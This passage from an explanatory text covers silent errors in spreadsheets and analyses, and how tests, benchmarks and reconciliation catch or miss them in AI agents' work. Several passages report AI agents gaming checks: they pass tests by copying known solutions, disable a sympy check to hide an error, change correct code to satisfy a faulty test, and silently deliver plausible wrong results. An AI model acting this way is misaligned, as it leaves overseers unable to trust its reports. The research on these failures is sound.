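At an error rate of 1% per cell, the chance of at least one error in 100 cells is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the 3.9% rate from the laboratory studies, it is 98%. At 0.4%, the lowest rate in the table, it is still 33%.

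Real spreadsheets can be much larger. According to Panko, 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas from the energy company Enron contained an average of more than 2,200 formula cells each. But people copy most formulas from one cell to the next, so an error in the original tends to appear in every copy. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that in the audit of 50 spreadsheets, each error affected about ten cells on average.

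Suppose the 100 cells contain ten formulas, each copied into ten cells, and each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong cells is still one, but the chance of at least one error falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. Each wrong formula affects ten cells. Panko avoids this problem by applying the calculation to formulas that someone wrote separately.

Copied errors also make error rates hard to compare. According to *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), Panko and Halverson argued in their experimental research that a copied error should count only once. If an error is copied across ten cells, an auditor who counts every cell would report ten errors instead of one.

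The formula also treats all cells as equally important, so an error in a table that nobody uses any more counts as much as an error in the company-wide total, which can change a decision. The 63% is the chance of at least one error, and the chance of a wrong conclusion may be much lower.

### Five missing countries

In early 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They reported that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of gross domestic product. Politicians in several countries cited the paper in debates about cutting public spending.

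Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result and could not. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and he found that one formula averaged 15 countries instead of 20, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In April 2013, Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a critique in which they calculated average growth of 2.2% instead of −0.1%. The error had gone uncorrected for about three years.

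The wrong formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from years of data that Reinhart and Rogoff excluded and from the way they weighted countries. A single bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting.

A result of −0.1% did not look wrong to economists who already expected high debt to slow growth. Someone had to repeat the calculation to find the error, and Herndon needed the original spreadsheet to explain it. Known cases like this one are a biased sample, because collections such as *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) can include only errors that somebody discovered and made public.

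### England's missing COVID-19 cases

From 25 September to 2 October 2020, thousands of positive COVID-19 tests did not reach England's contact tracers. Public Health England identified the problem overnight on Friday 2 October and found 15,841 missing cases (*PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases*, 2020). More than three quarters of them dated from the last three days of that period.

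Laboratories sent their results as text files, which the agency loaded into Excel templates. The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases* says these templates used an old file format that held about 65,000 rows, or roughly 1,400 cases, and left out any cases beyond that. An official explanation published by UK Parliament says instead that some Excel files exceeded a size threshold and did not upload. The accounts differ on whether part of a file or the whole file went missing, but in both, the system published its daily figures as usual.

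The missing cases averaged almost 2,000 a day when England was reporting about 8,200 a day, so the totals still looked believable. The people who had taken the tests could not notice the problem either, because they received their results normally. Opposition politicians asked for diagrams of the data process. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 5th October 2020* (2020), the health secretary, Matt Hancock, replied that such a diagram would not necessarily have shown a limit on file size.

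The detection delay ranged from a week for the earliest cases to less than a day for the last. The agency then quickly sent every outstanding case to the tracers, finishing by 1 a.m. on 3 October. This was still too late for many people. In a letter to the head of the tracing programme, Clark (2020), chair of a House of Commons committee, cited scientific advice that contacts should isolate within 48 to 72 hours.

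In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same period. Tracers finished work on the delayed cases a median of six days after the test, instead of three. Infected contacts of the delayed cases passed the virus to 7.9% of the people they met outside their household, compared with 5.9% in the other group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

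An earlier model had estimated more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths. It used regional statistics, which include contacts that nobody reported but also reflect other causes of the rise in infections. Findlater and colleagues had stronger evidence because they followed the affected people directly, but tracers reached only about half of the reported contacts, and deaths were too rare to reveal a small effect. Researchers could not agree on how much harm the error had done, even though they had complete records of which cases went missing.

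### Genes that turned into dates

Some abbreviated gene names look like dates. When someone opens a list of genes in Excel, the program changes SEPT2 to 2 September and MARCH1 to 1 March without warning. Researchers first described the problem in 2004.

For *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta searched 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. A program flagged suspicious files, and the researchers opened each one to confirm the error. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel, 704 (19.6%) contained gene names that Excel had converted. In 166 of the affected files, nothing else identified the genes, so a reader could not reliably restore the names.

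*Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), a later count covering 2014 to 2020, found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 30.9%. The rate stayed between 28% and 33% in every year examined, so the result does not show that the problem was getting worse. The new count covered many more journals, and its program also detected names that had become five-digit numbers, which is how spreadsheets store dates internally.

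Abeysooriya and colleagues suggest that these numbers can explain the higher rate. The numbers accounted for 15.7% of the affected files in a subsample. If about the same share of affected papers had only this kind of error, leaving those papers out would lower the rate from 30.9% to about 26%, still well above 19.6%. The wider choice of journals probably explains much of the remaining difference.

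The publicity in 2016 did not reduce the error rate. The committee that names human genes has since renamed some, changing SEPT1 to SEPTIN1, for example, but month names in other languages conflict with other gene names. In one file, the gene TAMM41 had apparently become "Jan-41" because the Finnish word for January is *tammikuu*. Google Sheets also changed, leaving gene names alone in the 2016 tests but converting them in the tests for the 2021 paper. *Gene Updater* describes a small sample from June 2022 in which 28 of 81 files with gene names still contained date errors.

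Some researchers argue that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, and neither count measured whether they do. But other scientists reuse the lists, and a search for SEPT2 will miss that gene if its name has been converted to a date. Anyone can find most of the errors by sorting the column, which moves the dates to the top, but few people did, so the errors lasted for years.

### Different answers without an error

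Two competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data without either making a mistake. They may disagree about which unusual values to remove or which other influences to account for. Researchers study this by giving many analysts the same data and question.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran et al., 2026) did this with AI agents. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the main quantity to estimate, but chose how to clean the data and fit a statistical model. It then had to state whether its analysis supported the hypothesis. A separate AI reviewer checked whether each analysis used sound methods.

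According to the summary in *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86% of the reports passed the review, but the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human analysts in similar studies. An agent's model and assigned persona both influenced its conclusions, even in sound analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data.

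The reviewer in the study by Bertran and colleagues was itself an AI system, so it may have missed errors in some of the analyses it accepted. But *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which describes 150 agents testing six hypotheses about financial markets, also argues that many empirical questions have no single best method.

An analysis contains an error if it departs from the question, the data or its own stated method. Reinhart and Rogoff made an error when their formula left out five countries they meant to include. Their weighting was a choice of method, which other economists could examine and dispute. If an agent makes such a choice without reporting it, the supervisor sees one number and cannot tell that another reasonable method would have given a very different one.

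### How often agents return a plausible wrong answer

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents fail at data analysis. Its 1,054 tasks, taken from three benchmarks, required agents to find data in different kinds of files, combine it and calculate an answer. An existing agent called DS-STAR, which repeatedly checks its own plan, scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these, it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. That is 38% of all tasks and 42% of those in which it delivered a result.

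In one task, DS-STAR had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It combined them without matching them by rank, so it paired each entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced 25 rows instead of five. The command ran successfully, and the agent delivered the result. In another task, an agent lost a year of data when it joined two tables.

Yan and colleagues built a system, RADAR, that checks some of these steps while the agent works. If the agent tries to select "United States" from a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the command and shows the agent the values that exist. It rejects a value only after reading the whole column, because a partial preview could have missed it.

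| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a silent wrong result | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors among delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Errors in combining or transforming data | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Errors in choosing data or scope | 17.6% | 15.6% |

As the last two rows show, such checks can flag an error when combining two five-row tables produces 25 rows, but they cannot easily determine whether "last year" in a question means the calendar year or the company's financial year.

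Yan and colleagues audited their own system and examined only runs that scored zero, so partly wrong answers did not count as silent errors. The audited runs all used one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and other models may fail at different rates.

The KramaBench benchmark includes results from human experts on the same tasks. The experts scored 0.768 out of 1, RADAR 0.723 and DS-STAR 0.484. RADAR reached 0.738 with a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The experts were much better at biomedical tasks and worse at wildfire tasks. These scores measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether the experts expressed more doubt than the agents when they were wrong.

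An agent is less likely to express doubt when the data contain no obvious sign of a problem. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents in 120 situations in which a tool returned an error or bad data. All five did worst when the data were outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or missing but came without an error code. The best agent handled 29 of these 40 cases correctly, and the weakest handled 13. When asked for India's current population, three agents reported a figure from the 2011 census as current, although the year was next to it in the data.

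### Agents that build spreadsheets

*MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested agents on building 101 financial spreadsheets. It assesses both the numbers and other qualities of a professional spreadsheet, using 129 criteria. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. Numerical accuracy was below 60% on tasks of at least medium difficulty.

Most of the numerical errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement, not from faulty arithmetic. One spreadsheet counted each employee's full monthly salary twice a month. Another compared gross profit including other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. A spreadsheet program accepts both calculations, and the second would look wrong only to someone who knew how the company had prepared its budget.

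*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) also found that models handled single edits moderately well but struggled to keep a whole workbook consistent. The best of four commercial spreadsheet assistants scored 15.4% on 30 difficult examples.

These figures are not comparable with Panko's, so we cannot tell from the 16% and the 94% whether agents are better or worse than people. An agent can fail a benchmark task because its sheet is badly organised, whereas the field audits mostly counted wrong values. The people in the laboratory also built far smaller spreadsheets.

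In *MBABench* (2026), several agents tended to type numbers into cells where a formula belonged. This creates a delayed error even when the first result is correct, because the typed number doesn't update when someone changes the inputs. People do this too. Panko cites a survey of a mining company in which about 30% of the spreadsheets had numbers typed over formulas.

### Checks that suit an analysis

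Many people check a result by asking whether it looks reasonable. This catches impossible values, such as a share of 140%, but not the believable errors described above. Even people who inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell miss many errors. Three other checks compare the result with something that could show it is wrong.

A control total is a number, such as a record count or a sum, that someone takes from the source and compares with the same number later in the process. Public Health England could have compared the number of positive tests that laboratories had sent with the number that reached the central system. The first count has to come from the laboratories, because a count from the template that had filled up would have left out the missing cases.

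Checks on individual records cannot replace such a total. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes agents that had to list all matching records from a data source that sometimes returned faulty data. On new kinds of fault, a program that checked the returned records reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but it also reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. In about four fifths of cases, the agent therefore gave neither a correct nor a wrong list. The program could remove records that did not belong, but it could not detect records that the source had never returned.

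A person can test an agent's analysis by running it on a small dataset with a known correct result, which serves as the test oracle. The dataset should contain the awkward features of the real data, such as a gene called SEPT2 or a country with two spellings. Where size matters, it should also be as large as the real data, because a test file with a hundred rows would have passed through the Excel template in England without any loss.

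Independent recomputation means a second person or agent starts from the original question and the raw data, without seeing the first analysis. In one audit that Panko lists, the auditor rebuilt two spreadsheets in a separate financial modelling language and found errors in more than 2% of the cells. For typed input data, Panko's earlier review recommends a simpler version, which is to enter all the data twice and compare the two sets.

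The three checks catch different errors:

| Error | Control total | Known-answer data | Independent recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results lost in a full template | Yes | Only with a large enough file | Yes, from the laboratories' files |
| Five countries missing from an average | Yes, by counting countries | Possibly | Yes |
| Gene names turned into dates | No, the row count stays the same | Yes, if the list contains such a name | Yes, with software that keeps the names |
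| Monthly salary paid twice a month | Only if someone knows the total payroll | Yes, with a suitable example | Yes, unless both misread the instructions |
| Two different definitions of gross profit | No | Only if the author knows the right definition | Only if the second analyst knows it |

A second run by the same agent is a weak form of recomputation because repeated runs may share the same misunderstanding. It does reveal instability, however. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models could produce different results even with the same instructions and settings, and it recommends many runs with models from at least two providers.

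Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 analyses wrong, and a second agent repeats all 100. If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, comparing their results would expose nearly all ten errors, because unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same number. But if five of the errors come from an ambiguous instruction that both agents misread in the same way, the comparison exposes only the other five. A supervisor will probably trust the five undetected wrong results more than before, because both agents produced them.

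When two results differ, someone has to find the first step where the analyses diverge. If one analysis has 20 countries after that step and the other has 15, there is probably an error. If both have 20 but weight them differently, the supervisor has to choose a method or report both results.

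## Tests and continuous integration as feedback for coding agents

A dataset with a known answer can expose a wrong analysis, but somebody has to prepare one for each new question. Programmers can reuse such examples by storing each one next to the code as an automatic test, and a computer can run thousands of these tests after every change. For a coding agent, they come closest to the feedback a driver gets from the road, because they reveal some mistakes within seconds even if nobody is watching. They mostly miss mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

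### From the first edit to the merged code

Take the import script that reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April instead of 4 March. If the project has a test for this date, the error comes to light long before it delays a renewal notice:

1. The agent edits the script and starts the tests.
2. The test program runs the script on the sample date and compares the result with the expected value.
3. The two differ, so the program prints a message such as "expected 2026-03-04, got 2026-04-03".
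4. The agent receives this message as text and corrects the date format.
5. The agent repeats the tests until they all pass, then proposes the change as a pull request.
6. A continuous integration (CI) server builds the project on a clean machine and runs the tests again, just before or after the change joins the shared code.

The agent is no better at reading dates, but its mistake now produces a signal, so it is detected within minutes instead of weeks and corrected before the script touches any contracts.

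OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two kinds of test that a coding agent's change needs. Some fail on the old code and pass only after the agent has solved the problem. Others pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards, which shows that the agent has not broken something else.

CI also finds errors that no single agent could have seen. Suppose one agent renames the function `get_price` to `price` while another adds a new call to `get_price`. Each agent's tests pass, and Git merges the changes without a conflict because they affect different lines. The merged program fails when it reaches the new call. If a test covers that call, CI reports the failure within minutes of the merge.

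When a coding agent retries a task until the tests pass, it delivers more correct changes but also more errors that the tests cannot detect. Suppose 50% of an agent's attempts are correct, 40% are wrong and fail a test, and 10% are wrong but pass. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the agent delivers 50 correct changes and 10 silent errors, and the tests stop the other 40. If the agent retries every failed task until the tests pass, with the same chances on each attempt, the supervisor sees 100 passing changes, of which about 83 are correct and 17 are silent errors.

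In practice the chances differ between attempts because each error message gives the agent new information. Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the task as intended. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models do this by copying a known solution from a project's history.

### A function that is wrong at exactly €50

An online shop delivers orders of €50 or more free of charge and adds €5 to smaller ones. An agent writes this function:

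```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The agent also writes two tests, which expect a fee of €5 for a €20 order and no fee for an €80 order. Both pass, but the function wrongly charges €5 for an order of exactly €50, because the agent wrote `>` (more than) where the rule requires `>=` (at least). The shop's software raises no error, and few customers will complain about a normal delivery fee.

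The two tests run every line of the function, so its line coverage is 100%. Programmers often judge tests by their coverage, but coverage measures only whether the tests run the code. *MIST-RL* (2026) points out that coverage does not guarantee that the tests check the results correctly. Two tests that called the function and ignored its answer would also reach 100%.

Mutation testing measures the checking itself. A program plants a small fault in the code, runs the tests and notes whether any of them fails, then repeats this with other faults. Each altered version is a mutant. In the terms of *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), the tests kill a mutant if they reveal a difference from the original program, and otherwise the mutant survives. Here are five mutants of the delivery function:

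| Planted fault | Fee for €20 (test expects €5) | Fee for €80 (test expects €0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` | €0 | €5 | Killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | €5 | €1 | Killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | €6 | €0 | Killed |
| `>` becomes `>=` | €5 | €0 | Survives |
| `50` becomes `51` | €5 | €0 | Survives |

The mutation score is

*killed mutants ÷ all mutants that behave differently from the original.*

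The mutation score here is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) likewise leaves equivalent mutants out of the count, because no test can kill them. For example, if every price is a whole number of euros, "more than 50" and "at least 51" always give the same fee.

The surviving `>=` mutant shows that no test distinguishes "more than 50" from "at least 50". A programmer who sees this will add a test for an order of exactly €50. The shop's rule requires a fee of €0 for that order, but the function returns €5, so the new test fails. After the programmer corrects the function, the three tests kill all five kinds of fault.

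This works only if the expected value comes from the shop's rule. Suppose the agent instead runs its own function with 50, sees €5 and writes a test that expects €5. The test passes and kills the `>=` mutant, so the mutation score rises to 80%. Another test, which expects free delivery at €51, raises it to 100%. The function is still wrong, and correcting it later will make the €5 test fail.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

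In this last case the test oracle is just a copy of the code's behaviour. Language models often write tests this way. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reviews earlier evaluations of model-written tests. In all of them, the model received the code as its main input, and all but one assumed that the code was correct.

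The paper's own experiment used 318 faulty functions from 17 Java projects, together with the developers' corrected versions. Eleven language models, two of them in two modes, wrote a total of 101,123 tests for both versions. A set of tests counted as detecting a bug if at least one test passed on the corrected code and failed on the faulty code.

When the models had seen correct code, coverage and mutation scores gave some indication of which models wrote better tests, but they were much less useful for comparing different sets of tests from one model. When the code might already contain the bug, coverage became unreliable. Mutation testing does not apply in that case because it starts with tests that pass, which excludes the tests that would expose the bug.

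In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), tests from ten model configurations killed between 90.2% and 96.2% of mutants. Human-written tests killed 88.3% on the 82 classes where they ran. A high score means that the tests would probably detect a later change to the code, but it is much weaker evidence that the code was correct when the model wrote the tests.

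More tests are not necessarily better either. Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of tests a model wrote and their mutation score (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a more targeted method, which shows the model the mutants that survived and asks for tests that kill them. The method also asks the model to repair generated tests that fail. This makes sense if the code is correct, but with the delivery function the failing test would be correct.

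Zhao and colleagues cite two studies that suggest a better source for the oracle. In one, models that had seen only faulty code could still write tests that exposed the fault, though less often than when they had seen correct code. In the other, documentation helped models infer what the code should do. An agent that writes tests from the shop's delivery rules before seeing the function can't copy the wrong `>` from it. It can still misread the rules, and if it also writes the function, it will probably make the same mistake there.

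Some behaviour has no test of any kind, which is how thousands of tests in Wu's personal-assistant system could stay green through 22 incidents.

### Unreliable tests and artificial environments

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on the time of day or on which of two operations finishes first. A few such tests can make a whole project's test result unreliable. If 50 tests each fail at random in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

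Programmers in such a project learn to run the tests again and merge the change if they pass the second time. This hides real defects that depend on timing, such as race conditions, which went undetected for so long in the Linux kernel. If a defect makes a test fail in one run out of 20, the test will pass the second run 95% of the time. An agent may also mistake a random failure for its own error and change code that was correct.

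Tests also run in an artificial environment. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions that some tests in the original benchmark could fail merely because of the operating system or Python version. These failures are visible, so they are less serious than errors that appear only in production.

Programmers often replace outside services with simple stand-ins during testing, so that a test does not charge a real credit card. Suppose an agent writes a payment function that sends the amount in euros, but the payment service expects cents. If the agent also writes the stand-in, it will probably make the same assumption there, and the test will pass. In production the service accepts "19" as a valid amount, and a customer pays 19 cents for a €19 book.

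### Security flaws in seven agent frameworks

A program can pass tests that check whether it works for ordinary users and still be open to attack. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, by Bai, Waseem and colleagues, shows how this happens in code written by agents. The researchers chose seven agent frameworks, which are the software around a language model that organises its work. Four of them divide the work among roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer, and three use a single agent.

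All seven received the same 150 Python tasks. In 85 of them, the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code. The other 65 came from real vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 ended with a valid result.

The researchers first checked whether the code was valid Python and passed the available functional tests. They then scanned it with Bandit, which looks for known security problems, and used a scoring method to estimate how easily an attacker could exploit it. In 252 runs, the code passed the first two checks but raised a security warning. Manual review found that 170 of these were silent failures and 82 were false alarms.

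| Type of failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left out a necessary protection | 82 | It kept a dangerous function call and changed the code around it |
| The agent introduced a new weakness | 52 | It wrote a password or secret key directly into the code |
| The agent added a protection that does not hold | 36 | It checked a file path as plain text, which an attacker can get around |

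In one task, a program built a system command from a user's input, so an attacker could have added their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe call. The tests contained only harmless input, so they passed. The tests missed both minor and serious weaknesses, and the researchers rated 22 of the 170 as critical.

In the frameworks with several roles, flaws often began before coding started. One planner divided a task into reading a file and formatting the answer but left out the requirement that users be able to open files only in a certain folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking that it was functionally complete. Each role followed the previous one's instructions, so none restored the missing requirement.

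| How the flaw reached the final code | Cases |
|---|---|
| The planner omitted a security requirement, and the reviewer did not notice | 31 |
| The architect's design omitted or weakened a protection, and the reviewer did not notice | 29 |
| The architect's design added a new weakness, and the reviewer did not notice | 27 |
| The engineer's code received no review | 20 |
| Other routes | 8 |

The 27 new weaknesses in the third row all came from two frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, which also produce configuration files and other material beyond the requested repair. Functional tests may not cover these extra files.

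The table may make the reviewers look worse than they were, because the sample excludes weaknesses that a reviewer noticed and the engineer then fixed. The figures show how flaws got past the reviewers, but not how many they caught.

Bai and colleagues selected tasks partly to find more examples of unusual failures, and every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Their figure of 170 out of 1,030, about 17%, is therefore not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same weakness. The shared model, instructions or tasks may explain this. Whatever the cause, a second agent built on the same model may be a poor choice for writing independent tests.

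### Patches that pass and are still wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the old code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. It never sees the tests that decide whether the patch counts as correct. Several groups have re-examined patches that passed.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. This supports the last step of the loop, in which CI runs every test and not only those near the change.

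They then asked a language model to write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' fix. It produced such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. A different result doesn't always mean the agent's patch is wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

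One of the wrong patches was for sympy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, the library rejected valid points with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The developers fixed the faulty check, while the agent switched it off in that mode. This removed the message, but the library now also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark counted the agent's patch as a success, although it had replaced a visible error with a silent one.

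In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote much stronger tests for the benchmark and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from its 30 best agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent fell to fifth place, and its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers examined, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

In one task, agents had to change how Django, a framework for websites, passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, and the developers' fix converts it to text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches that lacked this conversion passed. A website whose settings contained a numeric password would fail the first time it used this function. This is a latent defect but not a silent error, because the failure would be obvious when it happened.

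The task description, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so whether those 25 patches are wrong depends on how much an agent should infer from the surrounding code. The same may be true of some of the other rejected patches.

Project maintainers judge patches on more than whether they pass tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 agent patches without knowing who had written them. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. METR measured this strictness by also giving them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR scores an agent with a 34% acceptance rate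 at 50% of the human level.

Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's style standards, so the result is not an estimate of hidden errors. The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Correct code that fails the tests

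Tests can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests for pylint, a program that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The task description does not mention this name, so an agent that chooses another name fails before the tests check what the function does. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description did not mention. For one sympy task, the tests covered three problems that the developers had fixed at once, but the description covered only one.

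The audit deliberately looked at problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the 362 unaudited problems were all sound, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, would be flawed.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as a replacement, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher classed 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

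Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named insufficient tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents that reviewed it did so in 4.1%. The agents may therefore be less likely than people to notice what a test leaves out.

When a test rejects correct code, the failure is at least visible, and a programmer who reads it can correct the test. An agent working alone may instead change the code until the test passes. If the test for the €50 order wrongly requires a fee of €5, it will fail once the agent has corrected the function, and the easiest way to make it pass is to put the mistake back.

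### Which remedies have measured effects

The benchmark studies indicate roughly how effective different test improvements are. The SWE-ABS figures are the falls, in percentage points, in the average score of the 30 agents. A larger fall means that the tests rejected more patches.

| Change to the checks | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Run all of a project's existing tests (Wang and colleagues) | 7.8% of passing patches fail |
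| Add tests that a model wrote with access to the correct fix (Yu and colleagues) | Average score falls by 10.3 points |
| Also test relevant lines that these tests missed | Falls by 11.3 points in total |
| Also add tests that kill surviving mutants | Falls by 14.6 points in total |
| Add a security scan and manual review (Bai and colleagues) | 170 weaknesses confirmed in 252 flagged runs |

Most of the improvement in SWE-ABS came from tests written independently of the agent's patch. Extra coverage added one point, and planted faults added three. But independence alone is not enough, since UTBoost, an earlier system that also used a language model to add tests, lowered the average score by only 0.7 points.

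Stronger tests also rejected more correct work. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 problems by hand and found that their new tests were too strict in 53, because they required details of the developers' own fix. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the final results. A company that generated tests automatically and skipped this check would tell its agent that some correct fixes had failed.

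A larger obstacle to copying these methods is that both SWE-ABS and the comparison by Wang and colleagues rely on an existing correct solution, which a company doesn't have when it asks an agent for a new feature. If the agent is rewriting or translating a working program, the old version can supply the expected results. For new work, somebody has to derive them from the requirements.

Held-out tests, which the agent cannot read, prevent it from fitting its code to the expected values. None of these studies ran the same tests both hidden and visible, so they do not measure how much hiding the tests helps. Hidden tests can still be weak, since the patches that SWE-ABS rejected had all passed hidden tests. Hiding tests can also become less effective. OpenAI found that the models it tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's published fixes, and a company's agent can learn what a hidden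 test expects if it sees the full error message after each attempt. Returning only "passed" or "failed" reveals less, but it removes the information that makes the feedback loop useful.

**Property-based tests** check a rule that must hold for every input by trying many inputs. For example, converting a date to text and back must give the same date. The rule has to be specific enough to expose mistakes. The faulty delivery function satisfies the rule that the fee never rises as the order gets larger. A stricter rule, that the fee is zero for every order of at least €50, exposes the mistake only if the inputs include exactly €50. With 100 random amounts between €0 and €100, in whole cents, the chance of that is about 1%, so the test should also try each limit and the values just below and above it. The patch studies do not measure property-based tests separately.

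These studies don't measure the effect of **production-like environments** either. The best argument for them comes from cases such as Wu's assistant, where the longest-lasting failures arose at untested connections between a program and its surroundings. The payment function that confuses euros with cents would pass any number of tests against the agent's own stand-in. One test with the payment company's practice system would reveal the error if it compared the amount recorded there with the price of the book. Even a careful copy of production lacks the variety of live traffic, so some faults will first appear with real customers.

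## Reconciliation, invariant checks and audit trails for changed records

An agent that posts supplier invoices to a company's accounts changes the records directly, perhaps hundreds of times a day. It may never write a program that could be tested before handling real money, so the records themselves have to be checked.

Accountants rely on invariants, reconciliation and audit trails for this. An invariant is a condition that must hold for every valid state of the data. Reconciliation means comparing two independently kept records of the same facts and explaining every difference. An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record of each change to the data, showing who or what made it and the old and new values.

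### One invoice and three mistakes

Suppose a repair firm charges a company €1,200 for mending a large printer and collects the money by direct debit. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction has equal debits and credits. The agent should debit €1,200 to repair costs and credit €1,200 to the account for what the company owes its suppliers.

The agent might debit €1,200 but credit €2,100. Accounting software adds up both sides before it saves an entry, so it rejects this one within a second and sends the agent an error message.

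If the agent swaps the digits of €1,200 and posts €2,100 as both the debit and the credit, the entry balances and the software accepts it. The bank statement shows a payment of only €1,200, so the books still list a debt of €900 that the company does not owe. A clerk who compares the books with the bank statement finds the difference. Because 900 is divisible by nine, an experienced bookkeeper would suspect swapped digits.

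In the third case, the agent enters the right amount but debits it to office equipment instead of repairs. The entry balances, and €1,200 did leave the bank, so both checks pass. The company will spread the cost over several years as if it had bought a printer, and this year's profit will look too high. The error may go unnoticed until an auditor reads the equipment list.

| Mechanism | Inputs | Timing | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
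|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The entry and a fixed rule | Before or just after the software saves the entry | Unequal sides, the same invoice number twice | Any error that satisfies the rule |
| Reconciliation | The ledger and an independent record | When the other record arrives and someone compares them | Wrong amounts, missing or duplicate payments | Wrong accounts, errors that both records share |
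| Audit trail | Every change, logged as it happens | After someone has discovered an error | None by itself, but it helps people find and reverse related entries | Changes that bypass the log |

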